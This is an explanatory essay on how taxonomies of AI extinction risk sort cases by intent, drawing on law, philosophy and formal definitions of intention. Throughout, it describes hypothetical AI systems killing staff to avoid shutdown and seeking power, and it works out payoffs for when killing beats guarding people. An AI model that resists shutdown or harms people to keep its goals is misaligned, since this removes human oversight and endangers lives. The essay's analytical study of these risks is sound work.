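# Deliberate harm, indifference and diffuse responsibility in taxonomies of AI extinction risk

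## In what ways could AI cause human extinction, and why sort them by intent?

Some researchers, including several who helped build modern artificial intelligence (AI), think AI systems could one day cause human extinction, but they disagree about how. In some accounts, an AI system kills people deliberately. In others, it takes the land or energy people need without regard for their survival. There are also accounts with no culprit, in which the ordinary activities of many firms and machines together leave people with nothing to eat. Some taxonomies of AI risk classify these accounts by intent, that is, by whether anyone meant to cause the harm and, if so, who.

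The accounts concern systems more capable than today's. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### Three reference cases

Three simplified cases bring out the differences. They are stipulations, and nothing in them settles how likely such events are.

In case A, a laboratory puts one AI system in charge of a long research programme. Staff can shut the system down, which would stop it from finishing the programme. To keep running, it kills them, for instance with an engineered virus, and then everyone else who could interfere, which eventually means all of humanity.

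In case B, one AI system needs electricity for its own project. Farmland is flat, cleared and sunny, so the system covers it with solar panels. Harvests stop and people starve. Their deaths don't help the project, and the system would build the same panels if people could live without food.

In case C, thousands of automated firms compete for land, water and energy. Each bids what a resource is worth to its business, and the bids rise beyond what people can pay for the food the land would have grown. No firm or system aims to kill anyone. No single firm could prevent the resulting famine by holding back, because a competitor would buy the land instead.

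All three cases resemble published stories. For case A, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an AI system at a social media company that realises humans might shut it off and sets out to gain the abilities to deal with that threat. Case C condenses a story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) about a "production web", a set of automated companies that supply one another and can keep operating without human workers or customers. The solar panels of case B also appear in Critch and Tsimerman's work, but there a whole economy of robots covers the farmland because panels pay better than crops, which is closer to case C. The two solar panel stories differ in how many parties made the decision, but nobody could tell that from the fields, since panels replace wheat in both.

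### Means, side effects and externalities

Cases A and B both start from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. A fictional example from Critch and Russell shows how misalignment can arise without malice. A company builds software that suggests email replies and learns from a single signal, whether the user sends the suggested reply. Users send more of the suggestions when the software makes them nervous about offending someone, so it learns to make them nervous. The company wanted to help people write email, but it picked a signal that measured something else.

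Case C may not require this kind of misalignment. Each firm's software could do just what its owner asked and make money, and the harm would come from the combined effects of all the firms' software.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Staying switched on is the standard example, since most projects go better if the system carrying them out still works. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people, if they had problematic objectives, would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans. The killing in case A is instrumental because the system has no hostility toward its victims and would have no reason to harm them if nobody could switch it off.

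In case B the deaths are a side effect that the system neither seeks nor uses. Critch and Russell compare this sort of harm to algal blooms, which take energy from the sun and materials from the sea and sometimes produce toxins that hurt other sea life and human swimmers, whose illness doesn't benefit the algae.

Economists use the word externality for a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it, as when a factory's waste pollutes the drinking water of a village downstream. In case C, each sale of land suits both buyer and seller and does no noticeable damage on its own, but together the sales raise the price of food for everyone else. Critch and Russell give lead in food as a precedent for harm that builds up in this way. The amount in any one meal is too small to notice, but it accumulates and damages mental health, and regulators had to deal with it because individual diners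 could not.

### Extinction, omnicide and loss of power

Extinction means that no humans are left. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, used this strict definition when his team studied whether AI could cause extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

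Critch and Tsimerman use the slightly wider term "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it. Vermeer's pathogen would therefore cause an omnicide without causing extinction. Extinction could also happen without omnicide, if people simply stopped having children. Critch and Tsimerman leave that route out because they see killing as more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

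People could also lose power over their future but stay alive. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre described this in 2023, in a New York Times article that also ran in the Oman Observer as *How could AI destroy humanity?* In his description, a "big machine" runs society and the economy, and people can no more turn it off than they could shut down the S&P 500 stock index. Some writers think this would bring humanity most of the way to extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, relies on the claim that whoever already controls a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology, and that an AI system in control would have no need to hurry. That may be true, but losing power is still a different outcome from extinction, even if one would lead to the other.

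Public debate often fails to distinguish human extinction from other AI catastrophes. Axios notes that when people estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, some mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Two people who both say 10 per cent may therefore be predicting quite different outcomes.

### "But how?"

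On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, now usually called the Statement on AI Risk. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The taxonomies describe how AI could cause extinction, which the statement left open.

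The sentence omits, by design, how extinction would come about. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. People who feared case A and people who feared case C could both sign it.

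The drawback was that readers had no mechanism to examine. The New York Times article called the warnings "notably light on details". Andrew Ng, a well-known computer scientist who respected several of the signatories, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023): "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He listed risks that he did recognise, such as bias, job displacement and concentration of power, and said he would talk to people who might be able to explain the extinction risk.

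Researchers had described many dangers by then, but piecemeal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave this as their reason for writing a systematic survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Critch and Russell, whose taxonomy is dated 16 June 2023, open with the Statement and complain that most research on extreme risks had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as replies to "But how?", which they call an ever-present question in policy debates.

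In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic had spoken publicly about the chance of extinction within a decade, Axios was still asking how exactly AI would kill everyone. It named two broad paths: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Case C, in which a market prices people out of food, could perhaps count as loss of control, but it doesn't resemble the examples Axios gives, which are rogue systems that evade oversight and attack infrastructure.

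### What a taxonomy has to do

A taxonomy is exhaustive if every possible case falls into at least one class, and its classes are mutually exclusive if no case falls into more than one. An easy way to get both is to ask a yes-or-no question about every case, then another about the cases in each resulting group, and so on, so that even a strange case falls into exactly one class.

Critch and Russell borrow the idea from fault tree analysis, which Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in 1961 to assess the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*. An engineer starts from the event to avoid, such as an accidental launch, and works back through the combinations of faults and normal events that could lead to it. Critch and Russell's tree starts from harm to society from AI, and each branch tests a condition. As long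 as the answers at each branch cover every possibility, the end points together cover every possibility too.

The comparison makes the taxonomy sound slightly more thorough than it is. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree covers only the faults an analyst considers realistic, not all possible causes of failure. Logic can guarantee that every event has a class, but not that anyone has thought of the events that might belong in it. Critch and Russell try to supply such events through the stories they attach to most of their classes.

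An exhaustive taxonomy is also easy to make. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a scheme that sorts disasters by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every disaster fits exactly one category, but the scheme is worthless because an extinction on the 7th calls for the same precautions as one on the 8th. Critch and Russell judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or points to interventions that would help.

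Even so, a scheme that is not exhaustive can leave out important cases. Critch and Russell find this fault in an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorted dangers partly by whether they arose intentionally or by mistake. That division assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. In case C, thousands of creators have different purposes, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the" creator intended the famine. Critch and Russell therefore first ask whether any unified group is accountable for the technology, and they put events for which no such group exists in a separate class.

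Making categories mutually exclusive can take more work. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories may overlap, since a state and an AI system could both intend to kill in the same war. They therefore put the categories in order and assign each event to the first one that fits. This gives every event a single category, but the category of a mixed case then depends on the order of the list as well as the facts of the event.

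### Whose intent, and who is accountable

Although the outcome is the same in all three cases, Critch and Russell sort risks by intent and accountability because knowing whose actions led to a harm, and whether they were deliberate, helps to show where new risks may emerge and which policies might work. The cases support this up to a point. In case A, there is one system to contain, and it has a reason to resist. In case C, people would starve even if every firm passed a safety inspection.

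Intent may even affect whether extinction is possible. Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and he concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that an AI system would need, among other things, an objective to cause extinction. If he is right, cases B and C might kill billions of people but leave survivors. However, the team did not examine the loss of farmland, and one of its findings casts some doubt on his conclusion. It found that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the mass of annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer imagines an AI system hiding the production of these gases from international monitors, but an automated chemical industry with nobody left to monitor it could, in principle, vent them as waste.

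The taxonomies below differ on whose intent counts and who is accountable. In case A, the AI system aims to cause the deaths but its developers do not, so the case is deliberate harm if the system's aims count and closer to an accident if only human aims do. In case B, one can at least look for the company that built the system and ask what it foresaw, whereas in case C each firm is accountable for a few land purchases and none is accountable for the famine.

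## When can an AI system be said to intend a death?

Calling the killing in case A deliberate and the famine in case B a side effect attributes aims to a machine. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over what counts as intending a death, and computer scientists have turned parts of that argument into a test for intent in software.

### Grades of fault

Criminal law grades offenders by their state of mind. The dominant scheme in the United States, according to Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute from which many states have borrowed. The scheme has four grades. A person causes a death purposely if that is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial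 and unjustifiable risk of death, and negligently if they should have noticed such a risk but did not.

If the system in case A were a person, it would have killed purposely. It could not plead that it would have spared the staff if they had left the switch alone, since under the Code a conditional purpose is normally still a purpose. In case B, the answer depends on what the system foresees. If it predicts the famine, it kills knowingly. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives a similar example, in which a campaigner blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The campaigner does not want to hurt anyone but is practically certain that the night guard will die. If the system predicts only a risk of famine, it is reckless, and if it never takes food into account, it is negligent at most.

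English lawyers call purpose "direct intent" and use "oblique intent" for side effects that the defendant knew were virtually certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that oblique intent can be enough for murder in England. An English jury could therefore find that the system in case B intended the deaths. Under the Model Penal Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so the same system would have killed knowingly but not intentionally. The claim that an AI system "intended" to kill people is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which usage applies.

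Intent is easier to establish when the harm is a means. Ashton cites an English case about a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further purpose. The same reasoning applies to the killings in case A.

### Means and side effects

Moral philosophers draw a similar line in the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing it in his discussion of self-defence. Under the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual illustration, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, so he needs them to die. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that just as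 many civilians will die, but his mission would succeed just as well if they all survived. Case A resembles terror bombing and case B resembles tactical bombing.

The resemblance does not excuse the system in case B. The doctrine permits a side effect only if the good is large enough to justify it, and plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful options. No amount of electricity justifies human extinction, and a system that gives people no weight has no reason to look for another site.

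Ordinary judgements about intent may not be neutral enough to sort such cases. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an onlooker who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman. If he does it to spare a rare wildflower, it is tempting to say that he meant to kill the man, but if he does it to save five people, the death seems like a side effect. Few outcomes are worse than extinction, so readers might call case B deliberate only because they find it appalling.

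### A formal test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention for artificial agents that does not depend on approval or disapproval. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have had no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless, so he intended the payout. He did not intend the loss of the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

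In slightly simplified notation, the central condition is:

E[ΣU | π] ≤ E[ΣU | π̂, with Y as under π in W]

- π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do given what it observes.
- π̂ is an alternative policy, drawn from a set REF(π) of policies that the agent could have followed instead.
- ΣU is the agent's total utility, or payoff, and E is its expected value given what the agent believes.
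- Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question. On the right-hand side, these outcomes take the values they would have had under π, even though the agent follows π̂.
- W is the set of circumstances, such as the weather or the behaviour of other people, in which Y takes those values.

The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative, π̂, if Y came about anyway. If the right-hand side is at least as large, the agent chose π over π̂ to bring about Y.

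The definition also requires that no smaller Y or W would do. Ward and colleagues explain why with the example of a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. No one of these benefits would be enough to make her give. She intends all three, and the test can show this only by guaranteeing them together. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter. The inequality would still hold if the newsletter were added to the set, but it holds without the newsletter too, so she didn't intend to receive it.

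The definition also covers instrumental goals. A robot that has to fetch coffee will acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off too early. It intends the result of each step, because it could skip the step if that result were guaranteed anyway.

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition uses a similar inequality, but the inequality identifies only which variable the agent meant to affect, such as whether a patient lives. To identify the intended outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that it must be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this condition can pick out outcomes the agent cannot control. For example, a video recommender that earns utility from viewing time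 does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends only this kind of viewing, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep.

### Cases A and B with numbers

Suppose that finishing the research programme in case A is worth 100 to the system, and that the effort of killing everyone who could interfere reduces this by 10. If it kills them, it ends up with 90. If it doesn't, they switch it off and it gets 0. Now suppose that these people were certain to die anyway, say from an unrelated disease. The system would then get 100 rather than 90 by finishing its programme without killing them. It would no longer have a reason to kill them, so in the original case it intended their deaths.

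In case B, suppose the electricity is worth 100, panels on farmland cost 10, and an equally productive plant in the desert costs 50. The system builds on farmland and gets 90 instead of 50. If people were certain to starve anyway, the desert plant would still yield only 50 and the system would still build on farmland, so the deaths are a side effect. If the electricity were certain to arrive anyway, the system could build nothing and get 100, so it intended to obtain the electricity.

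A small change to case B reverses the verdict. Suppose the desert plant costs only 5, but people would cut its cables if they were still alive, leaving it worthless. The system builds on farmland so that these people starve and cannot cut the cables.

| | What the system does | Best alternative | Best alternative if people die anyway | Does it intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Kills: 90 | Does not kill: 0 | Does not kill: 100 | Yes |
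| Case B | Farmland: 90 | Desert: 50 | Desert: 50 | No |
| Case B with saboteurs | Farmland: 90 | Builds nothing: 0 | Desert: 95 | Yes |

Someone watching the panels go up could not distinguish the cases in the last two rows. They differ in what the system would have done if the people had posed no threat, and finding that out requires an experiment or access to the system's reasoning.

The test also cannot distinguish indifference from regret, because it classes the deaths as unintended in both cases. If the system in the original case B had some slight regard for people, and the famine therefore lowered the value it gave farmland by 10, it would still prefer farmland to the desert by 80 to 50, and guaranteeing the deaths would still not change its choice.

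Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, thinks that a test of direct intent alone fails to count too many killings as intentional. For example, the owner of a plane bombs it for the insurance. If the insurance has a payoff of 100 and going shopping instead has a payoff of 1, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the owner did not intend the passengers to die. Ashton therefore adds a formal definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds some threshold, given either that the agent acts or that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the passengers are dead whenever it goes off and the insurer pays.

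This definition covers case B as long as the system predicts the famine, even if its project would probably fail. It doesn't refer to payoffs, so a court would need to know only the system's broad aim and what it predicted would happen. Ashton expects algorithms to commit crimes more often as a side effect than on purpose, because they pursue one outcome single-mindedly and lack common sense. If that is right, oblique intent could matter more for AI than direct intent.

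One can also set intention aside and measure blame directly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the blameworthiness of an action a for an outcome, compared with an alternative a′, as:

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much likelier the outcome is under a than under a′ (or zero if it is no likelier), c is the cost of an action, and N determines how much cost counts as an excuse (the larger N is, the less it counts). The final score is the highest over all alternatives. In case B, building in the desert would have saved everyone, so δ is 1, and it would have cost 40 more. With N at 1,000, the system's blameworthiness is at least 0.96. In case A, letting the staff switch the system off would also have saved everyone. Even if losing the whole programme counts as a cost of 100, which is 90 more than the cost of killing, the score is 0.91. The formula has no term for intention,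 so the indifferent system is no less blameworthy than the deliberate killer by this measure.

### Many firms, no single policy

The test of intention requires one agent with one policy and one set of payoffs, and the market in case C has none of these. The test can be applied to each firm separately. A firm that profits from a plot of land would still buy it if a famine were certain, so the firm doesn't intend the famine. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause something that would happen whatever it did, and in case C a competitor would buy the land if the firm held back.

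Read literally, Ashton's formula for oblique intent requires only that the side effect be very likely given the action, not that the action make it more likely. Every firm that foresees the famine would then obliquely intend it, but so would a person who foresees it and does something unrelated. The English jury direction avoids this odd result because it requires the death to be a virtual certainty as a result of what the defendant did.

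The firms in case C do not seem to have a collective intention, because they are competitors and have agreed on nothing. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that philosophers usually locate intention in individuals, but that there is also a developed literature on collective intention. The *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation as a person where relevant. But a corporation has directors who can adopt a plan, and a cartel that agreed to buy up the world's farmland would also have a plan.

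Blaming a group may be easier than attributing an intention to it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects 10 others to overfish, so he does too. By the formula above, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero because his choice makes almost no difference, yet the group is clearly to blame.

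Friedenberg and Halpern judge the group's blame by how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for catch limits. The group bears little blame if its members share no language, which makes coordination nearly impossible, and a lot if they could easily have agreed. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds to the total over every order in which the group could assemble. Identical members get equal shares, so if the group's blameworthiness were 0.9, each of 100 identical fishermen would carry 0.009.

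For case C, this makes blame depend on whether the firms could have agreed to leave enough farmland alone or persuaded a government to require it. With thousands of firms, each firm's share of the blame would still be tiny.

### Bodies as raw material

A harder case for the test is a single system that takes people apart to use the atoms in their bodies. Suppose the system gains 100 from the material and loses 10 by extracting it. If the people were certain to die anyway but their bodies stayed intact, the system would still take the bodies apart, for a net gain of 90, because it would gain nothing by leaving them alone. The test therefore implies that the system intended to get the material and that the deaths were a side effect.

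That seems wrong, since nobody can survive the process. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp begin *Quinn on Double Effect* with a Talmudic saying that someone who cuts off a chicken's head cannot disclaim responsibility for its death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, credits Philippa Foot's article on abortion and double effect with first posing it. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, describes it as a worry about how finely we can divide intentions. If we can always separate what an agent wanted from the harm that came with it, hardly anyone ever intends harm. The obvious fix is to treat some things as too close to harm to separate from it, but it is very hard to draw that line without being arbitrary.

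Even in case A, the deaths could be described as foreseen rather than intended. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) discusses a person whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that this person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing that he will die. Similarly, the system in case A needs the staff to stop interfering, and their deaths add nothing once they have stopped.

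The same problem arises in the formal definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which someone diverts a trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If the model of this case has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted it intended the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention depends on the model, and suggest that a single variable is appropriate when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

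Whether an AI system intends the deaths in the raw-material case depends on how its own model represents people. The system intends them if it represents "taken apart" and "dead" as the same event, but not if it represents them as separate events. A system that represents people only as deposits of carbon has no variable for death, so it could neither intend nor foresee one. That would be an odd result, because the system with the crudest view of human beings would have the best defence against the charge of intending their deaths.

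Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offers an alternative test that seems better suited to the raw-material case. He asks whether the agent intended to affect the victims in some way that brings them harm, rather than whether it intended the harm itself. Such action is harder to justify because it presumes that the victim is available for one's purposes. The raw-material system clearly acts on that presumption. The system in case A also has plans for the staff, even if only to get them out of the way. The system in case B has no plans for anybody, so Quinn's distinction groups the raw-material case with case A rather than case B.

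A drawback of his category is that it includes some actions that people admire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others, and so directly involves himself in the protective act. It reports that the closeness problem has no clear resolution yet, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection remains unsolved. The law largely avoids the difficulty by treating practical certainty about the result as a serious grade of fault in itself. A system that knew that taking people apart kills them would meet that standard.

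### Do machines have intentions at all?

Everything above assumes that an AI system can intend something. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), which sets out to measure "functional intentionality", cites a legal work whose title states the contrary view, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. Many machine learning researchers are cautious too. Ward and colleagues mention Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to language models, and a study of lying by language models that defines lying without reference to intent. The wording of the law also gives the sceptics some support, because if purpose requires a *conscious* object and machines are not conscious, then even the system in case A has no purpose.

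One reply is that intention can be usefully defined without consciousness. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets aside consciousness and free will, and notes that much of the theory of intention applies to any planner with goals and limited resources. Courts already infer people's intentions from their words and conduct. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who reminded a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to go by what he did and said. *Operational Agency* (2026) builds on this practice by proposing to treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for a guilty mind, much as courts infer a company's intent from its policies.

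Ward and colleagues have a version of their test that uses only behaviour, so an observer doesn't need to know the agent's payoffs or beliefs. The observer makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes what it does. If so, the agent "behaviourally intended" the outcome, provided, as before, that no smaller set would do. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

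They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One AI player had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this player, it kept going right, so it had not intended to get the coin. A player trained with coins in varied places did change course.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as it would if "monkey" were an instrumental goal. Each demonstration was a single conversation, and the aims came from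 the prompt.

In one demonstration that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the French text was about, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, which was all the experimenters meant it to do.

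The behavioural test is also very permissive, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat passes it, because it leaves the heating off if something else is certain to keep the room warm. They reply that ascribing intentions to a system makes more sense the better we can model it as a rational agent, so intention is a matter of degree. That seems a fair answer for cases A and B, since a system able to outmanoeuvre all of humanity would have to adapt far more flexibly than a thermostat. But it doesn't show that such a system would deserve blame or punishment, which may well depend on consciousness.

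Extinction also poses a practical obstacle, because nobody can make everyone's death certain and then watch what a system does. An investigator would have to use a simulation or a much smaller stake, as experiments on the motives of current models do, or examine the system's predictions directly. Ashton points out that software is easier to inspect in this way than a human mind, but that some learning algorithms choose actions without explicitly predicting their results. If the system in case B used such an algorithm, an investigator might find no forecast of the famine.

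## Why might one AI system kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect?

Cases A and B assume that a system kills everyone. People who take such outcomes seriously also have to explain why a system would do it, and most of their explanations involve no ill will.

### People as obstacles

The off switch in case A is only one reason the system might target people. The staff could also change the system's goals, which would be about as bad for achieving its present goals as a shutdown. People also use land, electricity and computer chips that the system could use, and they would probably fight to keep them.

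An AI might also kill everyone to stop people from building a competitor. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, gives this reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. If humanity has just built one superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person, it can presumably build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone could not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than protecting every piece of infrastructure against a future rival, or monitoring people who are doing their best to avoid it.

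Strictly speaking, these are reasons to make people harmless, and killing is only one way to do that. The system could also hide, bargain or put guards on every laboratory. Suppose that finishing its project is worth V. Guarding people costs m and leaves a probability q that they stop the project anyway. Killing them costs k and leaves a probability r that the project fails, perhaps because the attack goes wrong. The system expects (1 − q)V − m if it guards people and (1 − r)V − k if it kills them, so it prefers to kill them if:

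(q − r)V > k − m

For a system only slightly stronger than its opponents, q could be large, and killing might look attractive despite the risk. For an overwhelmingly powerful system, q and r are both close to zero, and the choice depends on whether guards take more resources than weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws roughly this distinction in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI system to win a conflict, and that such a system might also make threats and carry them out. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance that humans seriously inconvenience it far below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several AI police officers for every person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep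 that person alive.

Early on, r may be the largest of these quantities, because an AI system needs chips, power stations and someone to repair them. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that a system that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain might also destroy itself, which it calls potential murder-suicide. A system that plans ahead would therefore keep people alive until machines could replace them. If that is right, deliberate killing is most likely at an intermediate stage, when the machines no longer need people but people can still damage them.

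### Hatred as a final goal

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If killing people were a system's final goal, it would kill them even if they were helpless, whereas the system in case A would leave helpless people alone. The test for intention counts the deaths as intended in both cases.

Few researchers seem to expect AI to hate people. *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, calls malevolence "less central than indifference". It describes the concern that a system will end up with goals mostly unrelated to humans and harm them because doing so helps it achieve those goals. Most conceivable goals don't involve people, and a company that trains a system to write software has no reason to reward cruelty. Human hatred presumably evolved among rivals who could gain by frightening one another, and it is unclear what in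 training would favor hatred in the same way.

There are also reasons to think an AI system might be hostile to humans. AI systems learn from human writing, which contains many grudges and stories about vengeful machines. Someone could also give a system a hostile goal on purpose. If a system is so powerful that killing everyone takes almost no effort, even a faint dislike is enough, and Christiano lists the possibility that AI systems "may just not like humans very much".

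This makes it hard to be confident that a system will be kind to people while dismissing the chance that it will hate them. Someone who expects a messy training process to leave a system with a little concern for people should probably allow that it could leave a little dislike instead. If concern for people is too specific a goal to arise by accident, that is also a reason to doubt that hatred will arise.

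An AI system that hated people wouldn't necessarily kill them all. If it wanted people to suffer, it would have to keep some of them alive, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which torments the last five humans.

### Atoms, paperclips and the whole Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known argument that an AI system might kill everyone out of indifference. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he imagined a system with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill people unless the goal took them into account. The system would neither hate nor love you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

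He later put the point in economic terms, arguing that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the system could have made from the same resources. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered the list of claims that included this one.

Taken literally, the remark about atoms is an example of the raw-material case from the previous section, and it doesn't describe a very strong motive. Eight billion people make up roughly one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, and they would not be much more useful as fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Soares replies that a completely indifferent system doesn't have to choose between the biosphere and the Sun, and would burn the biosphere as long as it got more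 energy out than it put in.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal and so prevents humanity from realising its long-term potential. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists this as one of his three types of catastrophic failure. The other two are "perverse instantiation", where a system satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not intend, and "mind crime", where it mistreats computational processes that matter morally. Bostrom's definition of infrastructure profusion covers more than extinction, since people could survive and still lose their long-term potential.

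The goal can be harmless. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a system designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Bostrom's 2003 example was a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. The two goals are unrelated, but more matter and energy would make either one easier to achieve.

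Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives several reasons to expect at least one system to keep going after it has a reasonable number of computers or paperclips. An easygoing system is not the most profitable kind, so a company that built one would go on to build a more driven one, or its competitors would. A lazy system might build a helper that isn't lazy, because that is less work. And if training leaves a system with a hundred uncontrolled goals, there is probably at least one that it could always meet slightly better with a bit more energy.

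The argument about a hundred goals may be the most important of these, because it applies to a system that already exists and doesn't depend on what anyone builds next. It assumes that some of the goals have no upper limit. Yudkowsky doubts that the many people who seem content with what they have are good evidence that minds can have limited goals. Nobody has ever offered these people the universe, so we don't know whether they would turn it down.

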